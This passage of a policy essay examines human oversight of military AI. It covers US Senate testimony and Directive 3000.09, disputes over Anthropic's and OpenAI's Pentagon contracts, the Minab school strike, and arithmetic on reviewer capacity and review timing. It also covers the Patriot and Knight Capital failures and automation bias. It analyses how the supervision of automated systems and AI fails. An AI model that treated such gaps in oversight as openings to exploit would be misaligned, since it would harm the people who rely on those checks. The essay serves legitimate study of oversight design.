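Rosen later asked Hegseth to confirm that there would always be a human in the loop when AI was part of a "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, he replied, "We follow the law, and humans make decisions." He added that this was "how we operate" and part of the department's terms of service. Rosen read out the directive's key sentence, and Hegseth again said that the department followed the law. When the chairman suggested that the answer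 was therefore yes, Hegseth replied that it was "we follow the law, absolutely". Rosen had to press once more before Hegseth said that AI was not making lethal decisions.

These answers may well describe what the military was doing at the time. But Hegseth never accepted the word "always", and a department can change how it operates without amending any document. "The law" is also a weak basis for the assurance, because he named no statute that requires a person to approve each attack, and the directive is an internal order. The sentence Rosen read out would not have given her the promise she wanted either.

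Lieutenant General Stephen Marks, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, gave a more careful answer when Senator Mark Kelly asked about human oversight at another hearing. According to a transcript from Kelly's office, Marks said that any system the department buys, and any commander who deploys it, must comply with the law of armed conflict, but he did not claim that any rule requires a human in the loop. Kelly replied that this body of law may not have dealt with the issue, and asked the committee to create a framework for humans in the loop.

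### Extending the nuclear rule to other weapons

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, does use the phrase "in the loop." It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The commitment covers the information behind a launch order as well as the order itself. Horowitz finds the phrase awkward even here, but thinks it arguably makes sense because nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and the decision belongs at the highest level.

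The commitment does not cover drones, missiles or ships' guns, although public discussion often mixes these with nuclear weapons. In April 2026 President Trump told Time magazine that he "wouldn't allow AI to do it" and that "it's a decision that a president has to make". Lee presents this as a boundary for lethal decisions in general. But presidents do not approve individual drone strikes, so the remark makes more sense if it refers to nuclear weapons or going to war. Gillibrand also combined the subjects at the April hearing when she complained that Hegseth had not ruled out letting AI make final targeting determinations "even when nuclear weapons are being used".

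A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin announced in March would leave the decision to use nuclear weapons solely to the president. It would also require a person to decide "when and how" to launch non-nuclear autonomous weapons. A commander could apparently meet that requirement by launching a munition into a chosen area, even if the munition then selected the target.

### Whom the flexible wording serves

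One defence of flexible wording is that no fixed level of judgment suits both a ship's gun and a planning staff. Critics reply that it most benefits the people who deploy the weapons. "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems," Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, said in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The article sets his remark beside the June White House memorandum, which promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who will carry it out. The argument applies at least as well to the directive, because the department interprets the directive's standard for itself.

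Tsotniashvili accepts that writing the directive into law would help, because the executive can otherwise reinterpret, waive or quietly revise it. But he doubts this would be enough. He fears that without a way to hold people accountable, the law might preserve "the appearance of human control" while actual control erodes.

A possible example comes from the first day of the war with Iran, when a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that old information had led the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for finding and evaluating targets, to target the building, which had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. He blamed the people who had not updated the database and those who built a system fast enough to make the failure lethal. Small Wars Journal also cites a report in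 The New Yorker that a person could go from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks. If people made those clicks before the strike on the school, then a human was in the loop, but this did not prevent the strike.

The directive's ambiguity can also work against deployment. Pelini was on the side that wanted the weapons, yet he read the policy as forbidding them. The department can settle such doubts for its own staff with a memo or a telephone call, but outsiders never see its interpretation, so they have to guess at it and cannot challenge it.

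### What the January 2026 memorandum changed

Some critics have understated what remains of the policy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the department's AI memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The public text of the memo, a six-page AI strategy that Hegseth issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), never mentions Directive 3000.09 or human judgment, and it does not repeal the directive or the requirement. The memo refers to a classified annex, so outsiders cannot rule out a secret change. But a secret repeal is unlikely, because in June the White House ordered an update of the directive and a defence official still cited it as current policy.

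The claim is therefore wrong about the public text, though the organisation had reasons to worry. The Department of War strategy tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the areas where they must remove "blockers". It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive "non-statutory requirements", which include the directive. The directive's own waiver is narrow, but on a broad reading the new board could waive much more. The strategy does not specify how the two waiver powers relate.

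The strategy could also affect AI weapons, because the directive requires them to be consistent with the department's plan for "responsible AI". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth redefined the term in a January speech as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department employs securely and within the law. The strategy orders officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with its instructions. The standard for weapons could therefore become looser without any change to the directive's wording.

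The strategy's most important instruction for AI companies required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. The strategy also required officials to use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military applications.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic already supplied its model Claude to the department for intelligence analysis, operational planning and other work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained on 26 February why the company would not accept the new terms (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He wrote that Anthropic's contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the company wanted to keep both exclusions. He used the term "fully autonomous weapons" to mean those that "take humans out of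 the loop entirely" and automatically choose and attack targets.

Amodei's exclusion resembles the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. The exclusion may not cover those, because they do not take people out of the loop "entirely". For the weapons it did cover, the exclusion was much stricter than the directive, which allows them after review. Anthropic would not have supplied them for the time being.

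Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and did not object to them in principle. He objected that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power them and that proper guardrails did not exist. He said the department had not accepted the company's offer to work with it on reliability. He also did not refuse to help with targeting in general, although Rosen, when questioning Hegseth, included "targeting" among the uses the company had refused.

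The department offered revised language shortly before the dispute peaked. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the new language "made virtually no progress" on either use. According to Lee, the company also complained that the compromise came with "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. That complaint is plausible, because an exclusion that applies only where department policy already forbids something adds very little when the department writes the policy. An outsider would need the exact wording to test it.

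Hegseth told senators that Anthropic's terms were like Boeing selling the military aircraft and "telling us who we can shoot at". NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that the Pentagon said it was not trying to end human oversight of attacks but would not let Anthropic impose conditions. The Boeing comparison has some force, since few people would want a supplier to choose targets. But Anthropic had asked to exclude a use it thought its product was unsafe for, which is closer to an aircraft maker's limit on speed or load. Much of the dispute was about who gets to set such a limit.

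### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement within days. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines. The contract language on the same page is weaker. It allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and forbids using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where a law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

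The directive, however, requires weapons to allow human *judgment*, a word the United States deliberately chose over "control". The clause therefore seems to let the department use OpenAI's model to direct an autonomous weapon unless some other rule requires human control over it. The nuclear commitment is one policy that would clearly trigger the exclusion. For most other weapons, the published red line is much stricter than the contract.

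The contract also cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. OpenAI said this would hold the department to current standards even if the law or policy changed. Katrina Mulligan, who heads its national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published language does not achieve this because it lacks a "freezing clause", which would fix the law as it stood on the day of signing. They read the sentence citing the directive as describing existing policy without creating a contractual duty.

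They also draw on Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railroad gave an injured couple free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the court held in 1911 that the couple could no longer enforce the agreement. In a 1996 case about savings banks, a promise to comply with "all applicable" laws covered laws that came later.

The railroad case is weaker evidence than Howard and Versweyveld suggest. In that case, a new law prohibited what the contract had promised, whereas a looser weapons policy would not prohibit the department from honouring a stricter standard it had agreed to. The savings bank case and the absence of a freezing clause support their reading better. OpenAI can reply that a dated citation looks like a reference to one fixed version, but the date appears only in the sentence on verification, validation and testing. The restriction on weapons refers to "Department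 policy" without a date. Even if a court held the dated sentence to that version, the ruling would preserve a duty to test weapons and would not add a requirement for human approval.

Several lawyers agree that the language does little to restrain the department. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said the department has to follow its own policy but can change it "whenever it wants". They were all judging the published excerpt, and other parts of the contract could be stricter. OpenAI's additions of 2 March concerned domestic surveillance.

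In addition to the contract, OpenAI relies on running the models in the cloud, keeping its own safety software in place and being able to end the agreement if the department breaks it. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not provide. The lack of an on-board model is a real obstacle for a drone that has lost its data link. But a drone with a working link could in principle receive targets from a model in a distant data centre, and the directive would class the drone as autonomous if no operator had selected those targets. OpenAI's safety software would then have to recognise and block the use.

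OpenAI also promises that its own cleared personnel will be "in the loop". These are engineers who help the government and researchers who help improve the systems. The company does not say that they approve each use, so it is using the phrase much more loosely than usual.

### The designation and the lawsuit

On 27 February, the day after Amodei's statement, Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the department later made the designation official. The label keeps a company from doing business with the Pentagon and its partners. Amodei had written that the government reserved the label for foreign adversaries and had never applied it to an American company. Sen. Kelly's office said the department relied on section 3252 of title 10, and Kelly pointed out that the statute defines the risk by what an adversary may do. OpenAI told the government it opposed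 the designation and asked it to offer every AI company the same contract terms.

Anthropic sued the federal government, according to a commentary in Small Wars Journal. By late April the government's position looked inconsistent. Rosen told Hegseth of reports that the White House was helping agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's technology. Hegseth defended his decision and called Anthropic's head an "ideological lunatic". On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Three days later Lee still described Anthropic as a former partner. A later ruling or settlement could have changed the designation's status, so anyone relying on it would need to check the court record.

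The underlying argument continued after the June White House memorandum. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* distinguishes who controls a deployed system from what the system may lawfully do. The memorandum gives the government control, with a clause against disabling systems, but leaves the weapons rules to the revision of the directive.

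### What the confusion costs

Developers of lawful weapons can face needless delay. An officer who thinks the policy requires a human in the loop may add an approval step that the weapon doesn't need, or may never ask for the weapon. Horowitz argues that imaginary barriers have become real ones in this way. The consequences could be serious for a base under attack by more drones than its crew can track, or for a unit whose weapons stop working when an enemy jams the link to their operators. The extent of the delay is hard to judge because the evidence consists largely of a few officers' remarks and former officials' accounts, and nobody quoted here gives a figure.

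The public gets false reassurance, because someone who hears that a human is in the loop will probably imagine a person who looks at each target and could refuse to attack it. The directive does not guarantee that there is such a person. Officials told ABC that the Army has sent nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East, but the public cannot learn who selects the targets from that news or from an assurance that the department follows its policy.

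The same misunderstanding can weaken new laws. Small Wars Journal reports that Kelly's amendment to the defence bill would write the directive into law and so block the removal of people from the kill chain. If the amendment only repeats the directive's standard, the law would still allow people to be removed, even though Congress would believe it had prevented this.

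## When the human decides, and whether there is time

A law that requires human judgment, as Senator Kelly's amendment would, still leaves open when a person must exercise it, and the timing determines what that person can prevent. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers. In live review, a person examines an individual action before it takes effect or while someone can still stop it. A clerk might check each payment before it leaves the bank, or during the hour in which the bank can still cancel it. In advance authorization, a person approves a set of future actions before the system chooses among them. The finance director might tell the agent on Monday that it may pay any invoice under $5,000 from forty named suppliers until Friday. In a review after the fact, an auditor might read the payment records at the end of the month. That is too late to stop a payment, but it may recover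 some money and show that the director's limits were too loose.

The company could truthfully say "people oversee our payments" under any of these arrangements. But the clerk may have too little time for each payment, and the director, who has all of Monday to think, can't foresee the forged invoice that arrives on Thursday.

### The time condition

A person can stop a wrong action that is already under way only if:

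**time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm**

The time to harm runs from the start of the wrong action until nobody can prevent its damage any longer. The email program shows each reply for ten seconds beside a cancel button, then sends it. If the owner needs three seconds to look up, twelve to read the reply, two to decide and one to press the button, cancelling takes eighteen seconds, which is eight too many. Even with a working button and an attentive owner at the desk, the supervision is useless for any reply that takes this long to read.

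Average times can hide a lack of time for difficult cases. An owner who needs eight seconds for a typical reply and twenty for a difficult one will miss the difficult ones, which probably contain more of the mistakes. The time to act also includes the time a stop takes to work. An order to hold fire has no effect on rounds already in the air. Horowitz describes a missile that nobody can overrule after launch. Supervising it after launch has no value, so any human judgment has to come earlier.

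The condition changes when a person is in the loop, because the system waits for approval, so there is no wrong action to stop before it does damage. The time available then depends on how much harm the delay would do. Most invoices can wait until morning, but a ship under missile attack cannot. According to Horowitz, a Phalanx crew switches the gun to automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person can track and engage. Live review would no longer work at that point, so the crew gives it up.

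Where the time condition fails, four remedies are available:

- A pause by default makes the system wait for a person before it takes a specified kind of action.
- A rate limit caps the number or size of actions in a given period, so that less damage occurs before someone notices.
- A narrower authorization reduces what the system may do while nobody is checking.
- An automatic stop halts the system when it crosses a preset limit, without waiting for a person to notice or understand anything.

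A faster reviewer is a fifth possibility, but people can speed up their reading only so far before they stop understanding what they read.

### How many reviewers a promise needs

A pause by default is of little use if nobody is free to end it. Review capacity is the number of actions that the available reviewers can properly examine in a given time. The staff needed to examine everything follows from a simple formula:

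**reviewers needed = actions per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer works per day**

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and reviewing each one properly takes two minutes. That is 20,000 minutes of work. A reviewer on an eight-hour day works 480 minutes, and 20,000 ÷ 480 is 41.7, so the company needs 42 reviewers.

A team of 42 is enough only if nobody takes a break or attends a meeting. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews, the company needs 56. The team of 42 also has almost no slack, since it can complete only 10,080 reviews a day. If 11,000 actions arrive on a Monday, 920 are left over, and the team needs more than eleven ordinary days to clear them because it has room for only 80 extra reviews a day. If half of the day's 10,000 actions arrive within two hours and need an answer within those two hours, the company needs 84 people reviewing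 at once.

We can also use the formula in reverse to check someone else's promise. Suppose a company says that people review all 10,000 actions, but it employs five reviewers. Together they have 2,400 minutes a day, or about 14 seconds for each action. That might be enough time to approve a calendar entry, but hardly enough to review a change to a payroll program.

A company that can't hire 42 reviewers can hold fewer actions for review. Perhaps only 300 of the 10,000 would be hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending money to a new account. Reviewing those would take 600 minutes, which two people can manage comfortably. The hard part is then writing the rule that sorts the actions, because any action it wrongly labels harmless goes ahead with no live review.

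### What checking a sample can find

Companies can also check a random sample. Suppose 50 of the day's 10,000 actions are bad. One person can review 2% of the total, or 200 actions, in less than seven hours.

Each bad action has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 50 are left out is roughly 0.98^50, or 36%, so the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one.

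That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because on average the sample contains only one bad action and the other 49 go unseen. The reviewer must also recognise a bad action when they see it. This is made less likely by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad actions they look at, the chance of finding any falls to about 40%.

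Sampling is much better at finding a fault that keeps occurring. If the agents make 50 bad actions every day, five days of 2% samples have a better than 99% chance of including at least one. A company that learns of the fault on Friday can fix it, although about 245 of the week's 250 bad actions will have gone unreviewed. If the harm from each is small and reversible, this may be a good arrangement. It works poorly for a rare disaster, because a single catastrophic action has only a 2% chance of being in the sample, and even then the reviewer may reach it after the damage is done.

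"We review the system's actions" could describe the 42 people or the one person. To judge the promise, readers need to know what percentage of actions is reviewed and whether the reviewer sees the sampled actions before or after they take effect.

### A thousand strikes in a day

By the same arithmetic, 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the American air campaign against Iran average one every 86 seconds (e.g. Responsible Statecraft, *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*).

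Several people can review different targets at once, so each review can take longer than that interval of less than a minute and a half. No published figure gives the time reviewers spent on each target, but if it were 20 minutes, a thousand targets would need 20,000 minutes of review. A day has 1,440 minutes, so 14 people working without pause could finish in a day. On eight-hour shifts it would take 42 people, as many as in the example of the company's agents, because the total work is the same. If each target needed two hours, it would take 250 people on those shifts.

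United States Central Command, which ran the campaign, could surely find 42 people, and perhaps 250, so the tempo doesn't prove that human review was impossible, though some critics imply it does. Staff could also have examined many of the targets in the weeks before the war. The pace also slowed as the war went on. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) counts 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or about one every three minutes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes. If each target took 20 minutes to review, five people working without pause could have kept up with that average.

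The calculation makes the official assurance harder to support. If a person properly checked every target on the first day, a few dozen trained people must have had the time and information to do so. The department has not published a record that would show this.

Software can also make review harder by speeding up the work that comes before it. Maven, the military's targeting software, condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If planners propose ten times as many targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the attention. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that one relevant group, Central Command's civilian harm team, shrank from ten people to one. The team presumably never had to approve every target,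 but one person reviewing 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day would have 29 seconds for each, while ten people sharing the work would have almost five minutes.

Planning before the war had also become less thorough. A 2022 Pentagon strategy on civilian harm called for more preparation before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration ended that program in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of noncombatants harmed over the following year. Some of them may have helped run the program and could be overconfident about it, but maps of civilians are clearly relevant to the worst known mistake of the war's first day.

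### What is known about the school in Minab

The missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab took place on 28 February, about an hour after the bombing began, according to a local governor cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The early count was 175 dead. Iranian officials later gave a somewhat lower toll of more than 150 people, around 120 of them schoolchildren, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

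Officials agree that people made the decisions. According to Harding, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that "the final decision is always made by a human", including what to strike and when. Amodei said the strike did not breach the company's red lines, whether or not the military used Claude in it, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". Amnesty International USA quotes that remark in a June statement. His argument holds for the red line on fully autonomous weapons, but that red line covers little, since software could influence every step before the final decision without crossing it.

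The role of AI in this strike is still uncertain. Central Command declined to comment on it, citing the investigation, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear how, and how much, the military was using AI tools in Iran. There is much better evidence that the information was faulty. A Bloomberg report, summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, supports Kevin Baker's point that the American database entry was out of date. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Semafor adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public sources showed a school there. Reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old images with new ones. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a comparison.

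The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September. According to AsiaOne, it found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces were responsible for the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. In the mission's view, American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's own findings. Its conclusion is compatible with President Trump's statement in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, because an attack can be reckless without being deliberate.

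The accounts differ on why the building became a target that morning. A report that a commander had just arrived would have left little time for checks, while an old database entry would have left months or years. Both accounts could be true if the old entry made the new report seem plausible. In either case, nobody checked whether the building was still military, which staff could have done before the war. Giving the officer making the final decision another 20 minutes with the same file would probably not have changed the outcome.

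A default pause triggered by the age of the information would have been more useful. If nobody had compared a target's file with recent images within, say, 90 days, the strike would wait until someone had. Central Command has since moved in this direction. The Yeshiva World reports dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before commanders authorize strikes. But Maven still cannot correct the main intelligence databases, so the same false entry could mislead the next reviewer.

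Review after the fact has been slow. An initial internal inquiry found American forces likely responsible, and the Pentagon then moved the investigation to a higher level. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until the department released the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department would not release the report until after the November elections.

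Meanwhile the campaign went on. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule could not have saved the children in Minab, but it might have stopped strikes on other targets with equally old files while investigators looked for the cause. Pausing the whole campaign would have been a great deal to ask in the first week of a war, and the rule would have given commanders a reason to avoid classifying any incident as grave. Pausing only strikes on targets that share the suspected fault seems more workable.

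### Approving a mission in advance

A target list compiled before a war is a mild form of advance authorization. Planners judge a building, and a crew acts on that judgment later, when the building may have changed. The use of an autonomous weapon depends more heavily on the earlier decision, because nobody has picked out the individual target.

One example is Horowitz's future uncrewed aircraft, which a commander would send to attack enemy bombers. In today's program, a pilot flying alongside supervises the use of force. Pentagon tests would first have to show that the future version could accurately target the relevant aircraft.

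How much judgment the commander has exercised depends on how broad the order is. If an order covers two hours over open sea, the commander can picture nearly everything the aircraft might meet. A broader order covers more situations the commander never thought about.

| What grows | A narrow order | A wide order | What the commander can no longer know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two hours | Until further notice | Who else will be flying by then |
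| Area | One stretch of open sea | The whole war zone | Which airliner routes and friendly bases the aircraft will pass |
| Target class | One model of bomber | Any enemy military aircraft | Whether the target will be a bomber or a plane carrying wounded soldiers |
| Change in conditions | The order lapses if a ceasefire starts or civilian flights resume | The order stands whatever happens | Whether the reasons for the order still apply |

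An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose the aircraft meets five planes an hour that are not enemy bombers, and mistakes one in a thousand of them for a bomber. On a two-hour mission it meets ten such planes, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 1%. On a three-day mission it meets 360, and the chance is about 30%. In an area with twice as much traffic, the chance over three days is about 51%. If the enemy then changes its tactics or its jamming and the error rate rises to one in a hundred, the chance over three days is 97% even in the quieter area. In every case the commander signed one order, and an official could say that a human had authorized the use of force.

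There is still a strong case for advance authorization. An aircraft that needs permission for each shot cannot fire when an enemy jams its link, and Horowitz expects a war in the Indo-Pacific to take place without reliable communications. The time condition can also favour earlier decisions, because a planning staff with maps, lawyers and two days can think more carefully than an operator with ten seconds. Armed forces have long accepted something similar with homing missiles, which find the target themselves and which crews cannot recall. Horowitz points out that the difference in the newer missiles is a smarter seeker.

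The objection is that the commander has judged a class of targets, while the harm falls on particular people. Under the law of war, those who plan or decide on an attack must consider the civilians it might kill. A commander who signed an order on Monday can't have considered the airliner that strays off course on Wednesday. Horowitz answers that a human remains accountable, but this only settles whom to blame, without giving the commander any more information about Wednesday. A broad order can even make blame harder to assign fairly, since the commander may plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen the event.

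The objection is weak against the two-hour patrol, where a person watching live would know little more than the commander did, but much stronger against the three-day patrol. Horowitz partly agrees. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to envision on a "cleaner" battlefield, and he finds it easier to imagine weapons that can accurately target ships or planes than weapons that can judge whether a person is a combatant.

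The promise that "a commander authorizes every mission" is therefore incomplete without the four limits in the table and an expiry date. Directive 3000.09 leaves the duration and the area to the commander. The scope of orders can also widen without new technology. Allam reports that the Trump administration broadened its categories of targets and lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force. A junior officer may know the local situation better than a general, but may also have fewer staff to check it.

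### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and the system can fire automatically or on an operator's command.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Tornado appeared to be heading for the battery, and the computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived,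 so the operators could not easily see what other units saw.

A person did decide to fire, and one minute was enough time to press the button. But the crew had no quick way to get the facts they needed to understand the situation. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so a pause by default would probably have saved the Tornado. But if the aircraft had really been a missile, pausing could have killed the operators, so few crews would accept that default.

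The board found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many such weapons from around the world. Under a narrower authorization, with criteria limited to the missiles that Iraq might have had, fewer friendly aircraft would have looked like targets, and the crew could still have reacted quickly to any of those missiles.

On 2 April another battery shot down a United States Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot. By most accounts, the system had displayed a false missile track, and a commander ordered the crew to bring the launchers to a ready state. The commander did not order anyone to fire and believed that decision was still to come. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. The best remedy here is to make the system pause by default until it receives a separate command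 to fire. A rate limit would not have helped in either case, because the first shots did the damage.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reviewed the Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a war with heavy missile attacks and few friendly planes overhead, and conditions in Iraq in 2003 were close to the opposite. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control. The advance authorization to fire had stayed the same even though conditions had changed, and the operators nominally supervising the system had to compensate within a minute.

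### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost about $460 million in much the same way on the morning of 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, published a detailed account in 2013.

Knight had installed new software on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old function, unused for years, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. When trading opened at 9:30, the old function began sending orders without registering when the customers' orders had been filled. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was making almost 1,500 trades a second and losing about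 $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff were on the loop, and they had received a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, the system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff did not act on them. Supervision failed at the step of noticing during the hour and a half before the market opened, when people could have prevented the whole loss. After the market opened, it failed at the step of understanding, because the staff could see that something was wrong but not why. In trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse.

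A rule requiring a person to approve each trade would not have worked at this speed. But a default pause before the market opened, while a second technician confirmed that all eight servers matched, would have taken a few minutes and prevented the accident. Deleting a function that nobody wanted the system to use, the simplest way to narrow its authorization, would also have prevented it.

Once trading had started, a rate limit could have given people more time to respond. The 212 orders produced almost 19,000 trades each on average, so a cap on trades per order would have taken effect early, even before anyone understood the fault.

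The best protection at that point was an automatic stop, and Knight already had part of one. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. By the time the staff halted the trading, the firm had unwanted positions of roughly $6.65 billion. At the average rate those positions grew, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. A connected limit could have stopped the orders then, leaving the staff the rest of the morning to find the eighth server.

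## How well human reviewers catch a system's errors

Knight Capital's staff had time to act on the warning emails but did not. Reviewers need time, but even with plenty of it they can still let mistakes through. The protection they add depends on how many of the system's errors they catch and how often they stop something harmless.

### Why capable people approve mistakes

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the owner of the email program sends a reply that gives the wrong date. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, as when the owner misses an urgent message that the program did not mark as urgent.

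Researchers first described the bias in aviation. In a 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed it to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks save effort on whatever a machine already seems to be handling, so they check it least when they are busiest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

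Reliable systems make this worse, because they give a reviewer little reason to keep looking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more reliable system can still be safer overall. Suppose a system's errors fall from 100 to 10 and the reviewer, now bored, catches half of them instead of 90%. Five errors get through instead of ten, but the reviewer now prevents only five errors, down from 90, so nearly all of the safety comes from the system.

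Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In the 1980s, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation", because a machine that takes over routine work also takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. The evidence for this with language models is still fairly thin. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainee doctors may stop forming their own diagnoses, but it relies partly on opinion papers and surveys. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular AI user said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

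### Rare errors and false alarms

Two numbers describe a reviewer's performance. The detection rate is the share of harmful outputs the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs the reviewer flags. Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, and a reviewer flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
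| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The reviewer raises 5,085 alarms, and only 90 of them, or about one in 57, are real. The share is this low even though the reviewer is rather good, because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, checking them all takes about 850 hours. An investigator who has just dismissed fifty false alarms in a row will be tempted to dismiss the next one too.

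Overall accuracy is a useless measure here. The reviewer in the example judges 95% of outputs correctly, but someone who approved every output without looking would be right 99.9% of the time and catch none of the errors.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real much more than catching the last few errors does. With perfect detection and the same 5% false-alarm rate, only 2% of alarms would be real. With 90% detection and a 0.5% false-alarm rate, about 15% would be. A company could also have a second person check the 5,085 alarms. With 90% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, that person would confirm 81 harmful outputs and about 250 harmless ones, so about a quarter of the confirmed alarms would be real, but nine more harmful outputs would get through.

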